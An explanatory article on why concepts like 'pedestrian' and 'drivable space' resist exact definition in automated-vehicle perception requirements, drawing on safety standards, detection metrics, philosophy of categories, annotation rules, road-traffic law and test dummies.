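# Writing perception requirements for concepts like pedestrian and drivable space

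## What a perception requirement is and why it is hard to write

An automated vehicle is a car, lorry or shuttle in which software does some or all of the driving. The perception function is the part of the software that works out what surrounds the vehicle. It turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) into statements such as "pedestrian, 30 m ahead". A perception requirement is a testable statement of what the perception function must do, for example "detect every pedestrian within 50 m". Manufacturers need such requirements for the safety case, the documented argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the road.

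Engineers know how to check a distance of 50 m, but it is harder to check whether something is a pedestrian. Someone has to decide whether a person pushing a bicycle, a child in a pram or a road worker sitting on the kerb counts, and nobody has produced a definition that settles all such cases in advance. Verges, tram tracks and flooded lanes raise the same problem for "drivable space", the surface on which the vehicle is allowed and able to drive.

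### One image, from the camera to the brakes

Many automated vehicles run their software as a chain of modules. *MoDitector* (2025), a paper on testing such systems, lists four: perception, prediction, planning and control. Suppose a car is driving down a city street at 50 km/h when its front camera records a woman stepping off the kerb 30 m ahead.

The image goes first to the detector, usually a neural network trained on images in which people have marked the objects. For the woman, it outputs a bounding box (a rectangle that encloses her as tightly as possible), a class ("pedestrian") and a confidence score, say 0.83. Engineers choose a cut-off for the score, and the software discards any box that scores below it.

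A single box gives an object's position but not its motion, so a tracker links the boxes from successive images. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a research vehicle whose lidar-based tracker smooths each object's track, keeps its identity over time and estimates its velocity. A camera-based tracker has the same job. The research vehicle's tracker runs a separate motion filter for each object class, plus one for unknown objects, and projects every object's path four seconds ahead. An object assigned to the wrong class therefore also gets the wrong motion filter.

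The planner uses the projected paths to choose the path and speed of the ego vehicle, the automated vehicle under discussion. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) splits this work into three stages, which choose a route, then a manoeuvre such as yielding, then an exact trajectory. The control module converts the trajectory into steering and braking. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 m every second, so if the detector first outputs a box for the woman half a second late, the car has already covered about 7 of the 30 m.

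Perception gives the planner a world model, which typically contains a list of objects. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in this model. The system may estimate an object's speed wrongly, miss the object, or mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist. The review focuses on other road users rather than drivable space. A road surface has no natural bounding box, so perception functions represent it as a region or a boundary, which has to be scored differently.

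Some developers instead build end-to-end systems, in which one trained model goes from sensor data to driving. In a purely end-to-end system, no module outputs "pedestrian", so a pedestrian requirement has nothing to apply to.

### How engineers score a detector

Engineers score the detector by comparing its boxes with the ground truth, which is usually a set of labels that human annotators drew on the same images. The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box around the woman is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6.

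Whether 0.6 is good enough depends on a threshold that people pick. At a threshold of 0.5 the box is a true positive, but at 0.7 it is a false positive, and the woman becomes a false negative, or missed object, because no other box matches her.

Two ratios follow from these counts, which *A Survey of Modern Deep Learning based Object Detection Models* (2021) sets out:

- recall = true positives ÷ all objects in the ground truth
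- precision = true positives ÷ all boxes the detector output

If the annotators labelled ten pedestrians and the detector produced twelve boxes, nine of which match, recall is 0.9 and precision is 0.75. Lowering the confidence cut-off keeps more boxes, so recall rises or stays the same, but precision usually falls. In a car, low recall means the planner gets no information about some of the people nearby, and low precision can make the car brake for people who aren't there. Benchmarks often summarize the trade-off as one number per class, average precision, and then take the mean over classes.

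All of these numbers measure agreement with the annotators. A recall of 1.0 means that the detector found everything they labelled as a pedestrian. If they left out the woman with the pram, failing to detect her does not lower any of the scores.

### From a hazard to a component that passes its tests

Safety engineers in the car industry start by listing hazards, meaning vehicle states or events that could lead to a crash, and rating the risk of each. They write a safety goal for each hazard and refine it into functional requirements, then technical ones, then requirements on particular hardware and software. Each requirement inherits a risk grade, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A (lowest) to D (highest) and determines how rigorous the development must be. Engineers draw the process as a V, with each specification refining the one above it down the left side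 and tests checking each level against its specification up the right side.

Making a safety goal testable can introduce assumptions about the world. *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues, 2012) starts from the goal of preventing unintended activation of the emergency brake. To make "unintended" testable, an engineer might require that the brake must not activate if the system detects no obstacle. This requirement relies on a theory that unintended braking means braking without an obstacle, and such theories can be wrong. The paper cites a court case in which the makers of an airbag had treated a certain acceleration as the sign of an accident. A pothole produced the same acceleration, and the software fired the airbag as its specification required, which led to a crash.

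Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) govern this work. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, meaning hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and expressly excludes nominal performance (ISO, 2018). It therefore applies to a broken camera but fits poorly when a working camera's detector misses a woman in a dark coat. ISO 21448 covers that second case under the name "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns risk from an insufficient specification or insufficient performance when nothing is broken (ISO, 2022). ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI elements inside the vehicle, including trained models whose outputs are inadequate (ISO, 2024). ISO has marked all three for revision. On 14 October 2026, it opened a twelve-week ballot on a new draft of one part of ISO 26262, and the draft's scope still excludes nominal performance (ISO, 2026).

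### Why a training set cannot stand in for a specification

Spanfelner and colleagues, who worked at the certification company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, saw that object recognition does not fit the left side of the V. No one can describe all existing objects and their classes, so developers collect samples, perhaps thousands of hours of labelled driving data, and let an optimisation procedure generalise from them. This leaves a gap between the safety goal and the software requirements, because only the samples specify what the software should do, and they don't cover images outside the collection.

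The gap also weakens the right side of the V, where the system is tested. Engineers can test that each neuron computes what it should, but they learn nothing about pedestrians from this. Testing the trained network on samples shows only that it handles those samples. Spanfelner and colleagues concluded that the proof has to come from validating the whole system against the safety goals. This is logically sound but takes too long in practice. If the goal is one collision per billion hours, a thousand cars driving day and night would need about 114 years to cover the billion hours once. Developers cannot wait that long, so they want requirements for individual components.

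Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, traced the difficulty to how people think. A vehicle in a human world has to recognise human categories, which people grasp partly through rules and partly through examples. The question "what is the specification for recognizing a pedestrian?" may therefore have no full answer, and perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". They still thought some requirements were possible, since a top-level one, "identify pedestrians", can be complete and traceable to a hazard. However, that requirement is no longer complete once a tester needs to know which figures in an image are pedestrians.

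Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, describe what a training set lacks compared with a specification. A specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs, while a training set contains a finite number of examples that may not represent the rest. Dangerous situations are rare, so the data tends to contain few of them. Traffic also changes after developers finish collecting data. Training doesn't verify the model either, because it fits the model to the same examples that would be used to judge whether it is correct.

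Salay and Czarnecki's remedy begins by asking, before any training, whether the requirement needs machine learning at all. They contrast detecting all pedestrians within 10 m, which no one can specify completely, with detecting obstacles within 10 m, which ordinary signal processing on lidar and radar can handle. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so for plain collision avoidance the second requirement covers the first. The research vehicle among pedestrians works partly this way. Alongside its trained detector, it runs a routine that picks out anything protruding from the ground. Salay and Czarnecki note that detecting obstacles is not enough when a collision is unavoidable and the vehicle must identify which obstacle is the person. More commonly, the vehicle must predict movement, because a person at the kerb may walk into the road and a litter bin will not. It can also be unclear whether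 something like a drifting plastic bag counts as an obstacle.

Salay and Czarnecki also measured the effect of a missing specification. They judged which of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262 remain usable under two conditions. They calculated the share of usable methods for each of the four ASILs, counting highly recommended methods double, and averaged the results.

| Condition | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
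|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification exists, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

So without a specification, about half of the methods no longer apply, even when engineers can read the model's inner workings. For a deep neural network that detects pedestrians, they usually have neither a specification nor a readable model. The table has no row for that case, but any method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is, so at most 0.26 of the verification methods and 0.52 of the testing methods can still apply. These figures are two researchers' judgement about which methods apply, and they count methods, not the faults each method would catch. They indicate how badly the standard's process fits, not how unsafe the product is.

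### What practitioners do instead

For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues held seven group interviews between December 2021 and April 2022 with 19 practitioners from five companies, including product owners, system architects, a test engineer and a safety engineer. The participants had difficulty writing requirements upfront. One said that it would be "impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements" by starting at the top and breaking them down through the V-model. But another described starting with a goal of no more than one collision per billion hours and dividing it among the parts of the system.

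Engineers tended to have trouble deriving requirements for the data from the vehicle's function. One could work out roughly how accurate perception had to be, but not how precise the annotations had to be, because that depends on how the software uses them. Another wondered whether 100% recall with 50% precision would be good enough.

In place of a full specification, the participants relied on the operational design domain (ODD) and scenarios. The ODD is the set of roads, weather, traffic and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. A scenario is a particular course of events within those conditions, such as a child running out between parked cars on a wet evening. Teams start with rough requirements, run scenarios, look at what the vehicle does and revise. This gives them something to test against, but they must then judge whether their scenarios cover enough cases. One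 participant asked about children in traffic, "Have I covered not just enough children, but also enough variety of children?" To answer that, a team must first specify the ways in which children vary.

The interviewers recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through personal contacts, so the study identifies difficulties but doesn't measure how common they are. The longer journal version, *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, adds that the companies assess quality by tracking key metrics over catalogues of scenarios.

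### Two halves: the concept and the performance

*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) divides a perception requirement into two parts. The concept specification defines what the system must perceive. For pedestrians, this includes position, extent, movement and activity, along with conditions that affect detection, such as clothing, lighting and how much of the person is hidden. The performance specification defines how well the system must perceive it: at what range, how quickly and with how much uncertainty, depending on the scenario.

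*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) includes a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 m with a longitudinal error of at most 1 m. Nearly all of the wording concerns performance. No current perception system can meet the requirement with certainty, so engineers have to restate it as a rate, which they can justify from the hazard. Only the word "pedestrian" specifies the concept. Czarnecki and Salay's working definition, "a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider", helps, but it leaves open whether someone standing on an electric scooter is a rider, and whether a man on the pavement, one step from the traffic, is within the road.

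The concept definition and the performance threshold are not independent, because the definition determines which objects count in the denominator of recall. For example, a requirement might set a minimum recall of 0.9 for pedestrians. If the test set contains 200 people on foot and the detector finds 190 of them, recall is 0.95 and the detector passes. Suppose the annotation team then decides that people on electric scooters are pedestrians too. The test set contains 20 of them, and the detector classified them all as cyclists. Recall falls to 190 ÷ 220, about 0.86, and the detector fails, though neither the software nor the images have changed.

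Redundancy is a standard remedy for weak performance, but it doesn't fix a poorly defined concept either. One interviewed engineer described running several algorithms in parallel on different sensors, so that they would rarely all miss the same pedestrian. That helps when the misses have different causes, such as glare in the camera and a poor radar reflection. But if every algorithm learned from labels that leave out people on scooters, they will all miss those people.

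## Why everyday words like pedestrian have no exact definition

Czarnecki and Salay's working definition of a pedestrian lists conditions that every pedestrian, and nothing else, is meant to meet. This kind of definition works well for "triangle", but for most everyday words nobody has found a list without exceptions. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists explain this in different ways, and the differences matter to engineers because a stricter rule or better data removes some of the difficulties but not others.

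### Games, furniture and cups

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein looked for a feature common to everything called a "game" and found only overlapping similarities, like those among the members of a family. Many games have a winner, but a child throwing a ball against a wall and catching it does not win anything. Some games need skill and others only luck. Rosch and Mervis illustrated the idea in *Family Resemblances* (1975) with four items that have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. Each item shares a feature with the next, but no feature belongs to all four.

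Rosch and Mervis, psychologists at Berkeley, then tested whether everyday categories have this structure. They chose 20 items from each of six categories, including furniture, fruit and vehicles. The vehicles ranged from car, truck and bus to skates, wheelbarrow and elevator. Four hundred students each listed the attributes of six items, one per category, with a minute and a half for each item. In four of the categories only one attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other two none did. Even the shared attributes were mostly too broad to define a category. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit but also of bread.

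To measure how much each item had in common with the rest of its category, Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of items that had it, then added up the weights of an item's attributes to get its score. Items with higher scores tended to have higher earlier ratings for how well they fitted people's idea of the category, with a rank correlation of 0.92 for vehicles and at least 0.84 for every category. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. Rosch and Mervis suggest that people feel sure a common definition exists because they think of the best examples, which do have a lot in common. An engineer who pictures an adult walking upright along a pavement could easily make the same mistake about pedestrians.

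These results don't transfer directly to pedestrians, whom the study did not include. "Vehicle" and "furniture" are broad categories. When Rosch and Mervis used pictures of narrower ones, such as cars and chairs, students listed many more attributes that all members shared. Something can also be an untypical member of a category and still clearly belong to it, like a pedestrian who crouches on a crossing to tie his shoelace.

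McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students whether each of 540 items belonged to a named category, then repeated the questions in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not. They disagreed with each other about moderately typical items, such as bookends, and often changed their own answers about them in the second session.

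The linguist William Labov had found a similar pattern with shapes in 1973. He showed people drawings of cup-like vessels with different proportions and asked them to name each one. As the vessels became wider, the answers moved gradually from "cup" to "bowl", and people switched to "bowl" sooner if he asked them to imagine food inside. In the formula Labov used to sum up the results, each cup-like feature, such as a handle, widens the range of proportions that people still call a cup.

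Some linguists think this pessimism about definitions goes too far. In *Cups and mugs*, Wierzbicka (1984) defined a number of ordinary words, mostly names of simple artefacts, to show that one can say what such words mean. Such a definition may capture very well what speakers mean by "cup" but still not settle whether a particular wide, shallow vessel with a handle is one. This matters for a perception function because it has to classify particular objects.

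### Cats, gold and vehicles in the park

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann described a different difficulty in "Verifiability" (1945). Shapiro and Roberts (2019) quote the central passages in *Open Texture and Analyticity*. Waismann imagines checking that there is a cat in the next room. He sees it, pats it and makes it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species, because nobody had such an animal in mind.

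Waismann called this open texture. The philosopher William Kneale suggested the English phrase for a German expression meaning "porosity of concepts", according to Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann’s Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*. Waismann thought that even "gold" had open texture, since chemists could one day find a substance that passes every test for gold but also emits an unknown radiation. He distinguished open texture from the vagueness of words like "heap" or "pink", which people already apply inconsistently: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot."

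Many philosophers would exempt gold from Waismann's thesis because they think science can discover where its boundary lies. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on that, but they find the thesis intuitively right for artefacts such as cars and chairs. The exemption is even harder to justify for "pedestrian", which describes a role that people take on and drop several times a day. No scientific property marks its boundary the way atomic number might mark gold's.

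The best-known legal example is a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a public park, which H.L.A. Hart (1958) discusses in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*. The rule plainly covers a car, but Hart asks whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He concludes that a general word has a core of settled meaning and around it a "penumbra of debatable cases". Objects don't come with legal labels, so in the penumbra "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". Hart was writing about judges, but the same is true of an annotator deciding whether a person on a kick scooter is a pedestrian.

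Hart later applied Waismann's term "open texture" to legal language, and writers on law now routinely cite the park rule as an example of it. But Ogleznev points out that roller skates and motorised wheelchairs are familiar objects that may or may not count as vehicles, unlike a cat that suddenly becomes nine feet tall.

### Four causes of the same disagreement

In a labelling project, all of this leads annotators to disagree. Their disagreement has at least four possible causes, which need different treatment, but it doesn't show the cause by itself.

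Suppose a vehicle must pass children more slowly than adults. The word "child" is vague because nobody can name the height at which a person stops being one. A rule can set a cut-off, for example by counting everyone shorter than 1.40 m as a child. Shapiro and Roberts do the same for "tall", with a cut-off of 1.835 m for men. More labelled images would show where annotators begin to disagree, but not where the cut-off should be.

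Open texture appears when something new arrives. A guideline from 2010 might have separated riders from pedestrians by asking whether the person sat on a vehicle or held its handlebars. Then motorized hoverboards came on the market, which people ride standing up without handlebars. Images from 2010 could not have shown how to label these riders, and later images that do contain hoverboards don't determine the label, so someone still has to choose it. According to Shapiro and Roberts, the options are to decide the new case one way or the other, let the word have two senses, or coin new words, as people did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

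A word can also serve several purposes at once. Cooks class tomatoes as vegetables and botanists class them as fruit, and neither group is wrong. Similarly, a woman in a powered wheelchair belongs with people on foot when the vehicle works out who has priority at a crossing, but she may fit better with wheeled traffic when it predicts her path. If some annotators have priority in mind and others have movement in mind, collecting more labels won't resolve the disagreement. Using separate labels for priority and movement will.

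The last cause is poor evidence. At night, a woman in a dark coat 80 m ahead appears in the camera image as a smudge a few pixels wide, though anyone standing next to her would call her a pedestrian. More data does help here. A later image from closer up or a lidar return can settle what she is, and more night-time training images can teach the detector to interpret such smudges better. But training cannot recover information that the sensor never recorded.

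Waismann himself may have blurred this last distinction. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces his idea back to Wittgenstein and criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. His cat story contains both. Patting the animal to make sure it is a cat is a way of gathering evidence, so it concerns knowledge. What to call the animal once it has grown to a gigantic size is a question of meaning, which remains even when everyone can see it perfectly.

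### Three groups, and a line that someone chooses

Hart's distinction between core and penumbra, and McCloskey and Glucksberg's results, both suggest sorting objects into three groups instead of two: clear members, which competent speakers include without hesitation, clear non-members, which they exclude, and borderline cases in between. A pedestrian requirement can then specify firm results for the two clear groups and treat the borderline cases separately.

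Often, though, the software needs a yes or a no, and someone has to draw a line through the borderline group. Wittgenstein remarked that people can always draw such a boundary for a special purpose, but had managed to use the word without one. The line has to keep the clear members in and the clear non-members out. A height limit of 0.80 m for children would be wrong, because it would exclude nearly every schoolchild. But how people use the word doesn't settle whether the limit should be 1.40 m or 1.45 m. A safety engineer would probably pick the higher figure, because passing a short adult slowly delays the car by a few seconds, while passing a child too fast may kill the child. That choice depends on a judgement about harm, which dictionaries and labelled images don't supply.

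The borderline group has no exact edges either, because people can disagree about whether a case is clear. A team can make the group wide enough that nobody seriously disputes the cases left outside it, but the firm requirement then covers fewer objects.

### Courts decide afterwards, detectors beforehand

Courts have always worked with open-textured words, but their position is easier than an engineer's because a judge considers one object after the event, with time to ask what the rule was for. Fuller (1958), replying to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, argues that this question always matters, even in apparently clear cases. He asks whether Hart's ban on vehicles in a park would cover a Second World War truck that citizens want to mount on a pedestal there as a memorial. He also imagines a rule against sleeping in a railway station. One man nods off upright while waiting for a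 delayed train, and another has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. The rule seems to be aimed at the second man, although only the first has slept.

The example has many variations. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) mentions an ambulance, a stroller and a wheelchair. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), Hart held that words settle the core cases, whereas Fuller insisted that a rule's language could never determine any outcome by itself. If Fuller is right, a pedestrian label needs a stated purpose even for easy images.

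Developers choose a detector's labels months before the network processes its first image of a hoverboard rider. The network then outputs a box or no box within a fraction of a second, with no means of considering what the labels are for. Hart wrote that someone must take responsibility for deciding whether a word covers a case, but here nobody has decided whether the rider counts as a pedestrian. The output depends on which training images the rider happens to resemble. Developers can later amend the labeling guideline and retrain the network, much as courts build up precedents, but by then the vehicle has already responded to the first rider on the road.

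Open texture rules out a final definition but still allows a useful one, which engineers sometimes overlook. Shapiro and Roberts write that people make a term precise enough for the purposes at hand, and that some indeterminacy may remain. A safety case therefore doesn't have to cover every imaginable object, such as a gigantic cat. Developers have to argue that unforeseen objects will be rare enough, and the vehicle's default response to them cautious enough, for the remaining risk to be acceptable. They can test that argument by counting how often their vehicles meet objects that no label fits.

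### Leaving the category out

The requirement may also not need the word "pedestrian" at all. The obstacle requirement that Salay and Czarnecki proposed in 2018 covers a hoverboard rider whether or not she counts as a pedestrian. Some confusions between categories are also harmless. Salay and Czarnecki (2022), in *A Safety Assurable Human-Inspired Perception Architecture*, note that mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist far ahead may not change what the vehicle does. Developers can therefore judge an error by the behaviour it causes.

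A vehicle still needs the category of pedestrian to predict movement and obey the law. If a traffic rule gives pedestrians priority at a crossing, the vehicle has to identify who is a pedestrian. When it is unclear whether the legal term applies to someone, it is also unclear how the software should classify them.

### An architecture modelled on human classification

Salay and Czarnecki's 2022 paper begins by reviewing three psychological accounts of how people store a category: as a rule, as a prototype (a typical member to which they compare new objects), or as a collection of remembered examples. The accepted view is that people use some combination. The paper also draws on the theory that people think in two ways, one fast and automatic, the other slow and deliberate. The fast process always produces an answer, and people use the slow one when that answer seems doubtful and they have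 time.

The proposed classifier copies this division of labour. It first converts the image of an object into a standard form that removes the effects of lighting, angle and partial concealment. A neural network then compares the result with stored prototypes or examples and outputs a class with a confidence. If the confidence is too low and time allows, a reasoning program considers alternative classes and uses fast classifiers to check yes-or-no features of the image, such as whether the object has wheels. The program can reason further about any result that is itself doubtful.

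Salay and Czarnecki justify the slow part with an argument about definitions. A cyclist is defined by having wheels, carrying a rider and moving by the rider's effort, rather than by appearance, so a network that learns only from images of cyclists can never be perfectly accurate, however many it sees. A bicycle covered in flowers might confuse it, while the reasoning program could recognise the flowers and disregard them. Similarly, Berry argues in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence* that the task of returning only images that contain a stop sign is easy to state, but no usable specification picks out all and only those images. Salay and Czarnecki's argument is weaker for networks that also learn from text and from images of other things, because they can learn about flowers too.

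When there is no time to reason, the planner has to act on the fast answer alone. Salay and Czarnecki suggest giving it a credible set, the smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level. Suppose a person is walking beside a bicycle, and the network assigns 0.55 to cyclist, 0.40 to pedestrian and 0.05 to car. The most probable class is wrong, but the 95% credible set contains both cyclist and pedestrian. If the planner chooses an action that is safe for both, it will be safe at least 95% of the time. This requires the probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that classes given a probability of 0.4 are correct 40% of the time. It also requires an action that is safe for every class in the set, which doesn't always exist.

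Salay and Czarnecki admit that psychology gives little support for this kind of caution. Most research on risky decisions under time pressure concerns gambling, where people in a hurry may take more risk. The architecture is also an untested proposal. Converting images to a standard form was still a research problem when they wrote, and they name unfamiliar objects as a key limitation of the fast part.

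The design handles some of the four causes of disagreement better than others. Credible sets were designed to handle poor evidence, where there is a correct answer that the network might miss. A borderline object has no correct answer to calibrate against, so a probability of 0.55 may only reflect how the annotators voted. The reasoning program can establish that a person is standing on a board with a motor, but it still needs a rule from its developers to conclude that she is a rider.

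## People who test the definition of a pedestrian

Developers who need a rule to separate pedestrians from riders can draw on several existing sources. Annotation teams have a rule about feet, lawmakers have written definitions, courts have ruled on particular people, and regulators use test dummies. These sources all agree that an adult walking across the street is a pedestrian, but they often disagree about people with wheels.

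### Who the hard cases are

People with wheels are the most varied group. They include wheelchair users, skateboarders, riders of electric scooters, and people pushing bicycles or prams. Some move at a slow walk and others at 25 km/h, and a cyclist can get off and be on foot within a second. Prams also make recall depend on how annotators count people. If a detector finds a father but misses the baby he is pushing, its recall is 1.0 when annotators draw one box around both and 0.5 when they draw a box for each person.

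A man lying in the road after a fall is clearly a pedestrian, since he is a person in the road and neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. He is hard to recognise because most people in training images are upright and have bounding boxes taller than they are wide, while his is wider than it is tall. Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023), in *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, note that the CityPersons dataset has separate classes for sitting people and unusual postures. If a team measures recall only on the "pedestrian" class, it won't learn how well its system detects the man on the ground. Posture also affects prediction, as a woman crouching to pick up her keys is stationary but will probably be walking again in a few seconds.

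Police officers and road workers on foot are pedestrians, but that label omits information a planner needs. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), an international treaty, an authorised official's directions override signs, road markings and traffic lights. The treaty recommends that officials raise an arm upright to stop everyone except drivers who can no longer stop safely, and stretch out their arms to stop traffic coming from any direction that would cut across them. After the second gesture, the official may lower her arms while the order still stands, so an image of an officer with her arms at her sides doesn't show whether the car may go. A road worker may stand in a lane for hours, and a planner that waits for him to finish crossing will be stuck until he leaves.

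People partly in or on vehicles, such as a driver with one leg out of the door or a refuse collector on the rear step of a lorry, also test the definition. Czarnecki and Salay's definition excludes vehicle occupants but doesn't specify when someone stops being one. Under the *Convention on Road Traffic*, a driver who overtakes a stopped bus on the side where passengers get on and off must slow down, and stop if necessary, to let them do so. This rule applies whether or not a woman on the bottom step is still a passenger, so, like Salay and Czarnecki's obstacle requirement, it doesn't depend on the disputed category.

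Mannequins, posters and reflections only look like people. If annotators leave a shop mannequin unlabelled, a box around it is a false positive, though slowing down for it does little harm. A life-size photograph of a person on the back of a bus is a bigger problem because it travels ahead of the car, which might brake for it repeatedly. Lidar can help by showing that the photograph is flat. A reflection is different because it comes from a real person. If a shop window reflects a woman who is about to come round the corner, a detector might classify her correctly but place her behind the glass, and discarding that box would remove a useful warning.

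### One foot on the ground

*Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz et al., 2024) describes how annotation teams arrived at their best-known rule for people with bicycles and scooters. Labelling instructions often start by defining pedestrians as people who walk or stand and riders as people who ride. Neither definition covers a cyclist sitting on her bicycle at a red light, which is very common in street images. Many teams therefore count anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian.

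The rule is short and easy to remember, and it concerns something that is often visible. Schwirten and colleagues illustrate its limits with six images. Two are easy to label. A person with a bicycle and one foot clearly on the ground is a pedestrian, and a person with both feet on the vehicle is a rider. The annotator cannot be sure about the other four, where one foot is barely visible, another is hidden, one rider might be a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, and one person may or may not be on a vehicle. The team could add a rule for hidden legs, such as always choosing "rider", but Schwirten and colleagues warn that annotators make more mistakes as the guide gets longer, because they cannot remember it all.

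Better images would solve those four cases, but the rule also gives odd results when every foot is clearly visible. A motorcyclist who puts a foot down at a red light becomes a pedestrian until he lifts it again, although he is about to accelerate faster than most of the cars. Someone on a kick scooter changes class with every push. If she pushes once a second and her foot touches the ground for 0.3 seconds, a camera that records ten images a second will produce about three in which the rule makes her a pedestrian and seven in which it makes her a rider, even though her speed and direction hardly change.

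The foot-on-the-ground rule works worst for wheelchair users. Read literally, it makes a man with his feet on the footrests a rider, but a woman who propels the same wheelchair with her feet a pedestrian. No team would want this result, and most would add an exception for wheelchairs. They can do so because they already have a view, independent of the rule, on how to classify wheelchair users. A foot on the ground is only a convenient sign that somebody is travelling on foot, and it works best for bicycles, the case that prompted the rule.

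### Legal definitions

The *Convention on Road Traffic* uses the word "pedestrian" throughout but doesn't include it in its list of definitions. It defines a driver as anyone who drives a vehicle, including a cycle, or who guides cattle or other animals on a road, so a farmer walking behind her cows on a road is a driver. A cycle is a vehicle with at least two wheels that the people on it propel solely by muscle power, "in particular" with pedals or handcranks. Read literally, this definition covers a skateboard and a wheelchair whose user turns the wheels by hand.

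The United Nations' *European Agreement Supplementing the Convention on Road Traffic* (1971) fills part of the gap. Countries that join it agree to treat several groups as pedestrians:

- people pushing or pulling a pram, a wheelchair or any other small vehicle without an engine
- people pushing a cycle or moped
- disabled people in wheelchairs that they propel themselves or that move at walking pace

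This list also has borderline cases. A powered wheelchair at 12 km/h is moving well above walking pace. Someone pushing an electric scooter with a flat battery is on the list only if their country counts the scooter as a moped, because the scooter has a motor.

Each US state has its own vehicle code. California's defines a pedestrian as a person on foot or using a skateboard or other human-powered means of transport, except a bicycle. The definition also includes people on Segway-style self-balancing devices and people who use powered wheelchairs because of a disability.

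In the English case Crank v Brooks (1980), a judge considered a person walking across a pedestrian crossing with a bicycle. According to the blog London Cyclist, the judge ruled that someone who pushes a bicycle across with "both feet on the ground so to speak" is clearly a foot passenger, but that she would not have been one if she had put one foot on the pedal and pushed herself along with the other. Under the annotators' rule, she would still be a pedestrian in the second case because she has a foot on the ground.

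In a later case about a man on a Segway on the pavement, the court held that being carried along on a wheeled machine, powered or not, can count as riding, according to Police Professional's *Criminal Law Week*. *Mini scooters*, a UK government page, classes small scooters with a combustion or electric motor as mopeds, a subclass of motor vehicles.

| Person | One-foot rule | European treaties | California | England |
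|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman walking and pushing a bicycle | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Foot passenger |
| Woman with one foot on the pedal, pushing off with the other | Pedestrian whenever her foot touches the ground | Driver of a cycle | Probably a cyclist | Not a foot passenger |
| Man in a powered wheelchair at walking pace, feet on the footrests | Rider, read literally | Pedestrian | Pedestrian, if he uses it because of a disability | User of an "invalid carriage", a separate category |
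| Man standing on a moving electric scooter | Rider | Not on the list of pedestrians | Not a pedestrian | Rider of a motor vehicle |
| Skateboarder pushing off | Changes with each push | Driver of a cycle, read literally | Pedestrian | Probably riding |

Only the woman walking with her bicycle is classified the same way everywhere. Some of the other entries apply a text to people its drafters may not have considered, so a court could decide differently.

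The sources disagree partly because they serve different purposes. Crank v Brooks concerned who counts as a foot passenger on a crossing, and the Segway case concerned who may use the pavement. A developer who copies either definition into a perception requirement also copies its purpose. Legal status also varies by place. A skateboarder looks the same to the camera in California and in England but has a different legal status in each, and the same vehicle may drive in both. One solution is for the perception function to output what is physically there, such as "person standing on a board with wheels", and for a separate table to give the legal status in each jurisdiction. Lawyers can then correct the table without anyone retraining the network.

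### Test dummies as definitions

Regulators who test emergency braking cannot use real people, so they choose an object to stand in for a pedestrian. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), created the standard FMVSS 127, which requires cars to detect and react to an imminent crash with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian. Its pedestrian tests use adult and child mannequins, both on foot. UN Regulation 152, which applies in Europe and many other countries, calls for a soft target with the human attributes that matter to the car's sensors. Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that awards cars safety ratings, also uses adult and child dummies, and has separate ones for cyclists and motorcyclists.

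Testing with a dummy fixes many details that a written definition of a pedestrian leaves vague. The dummy has a set height, shape and walking speed, and two laboratories can buy the same model. But the test measures whether the car reacts to something that resembles a pedestrian, so a detector that recognised the dummy as plastic and ignored it would fail.

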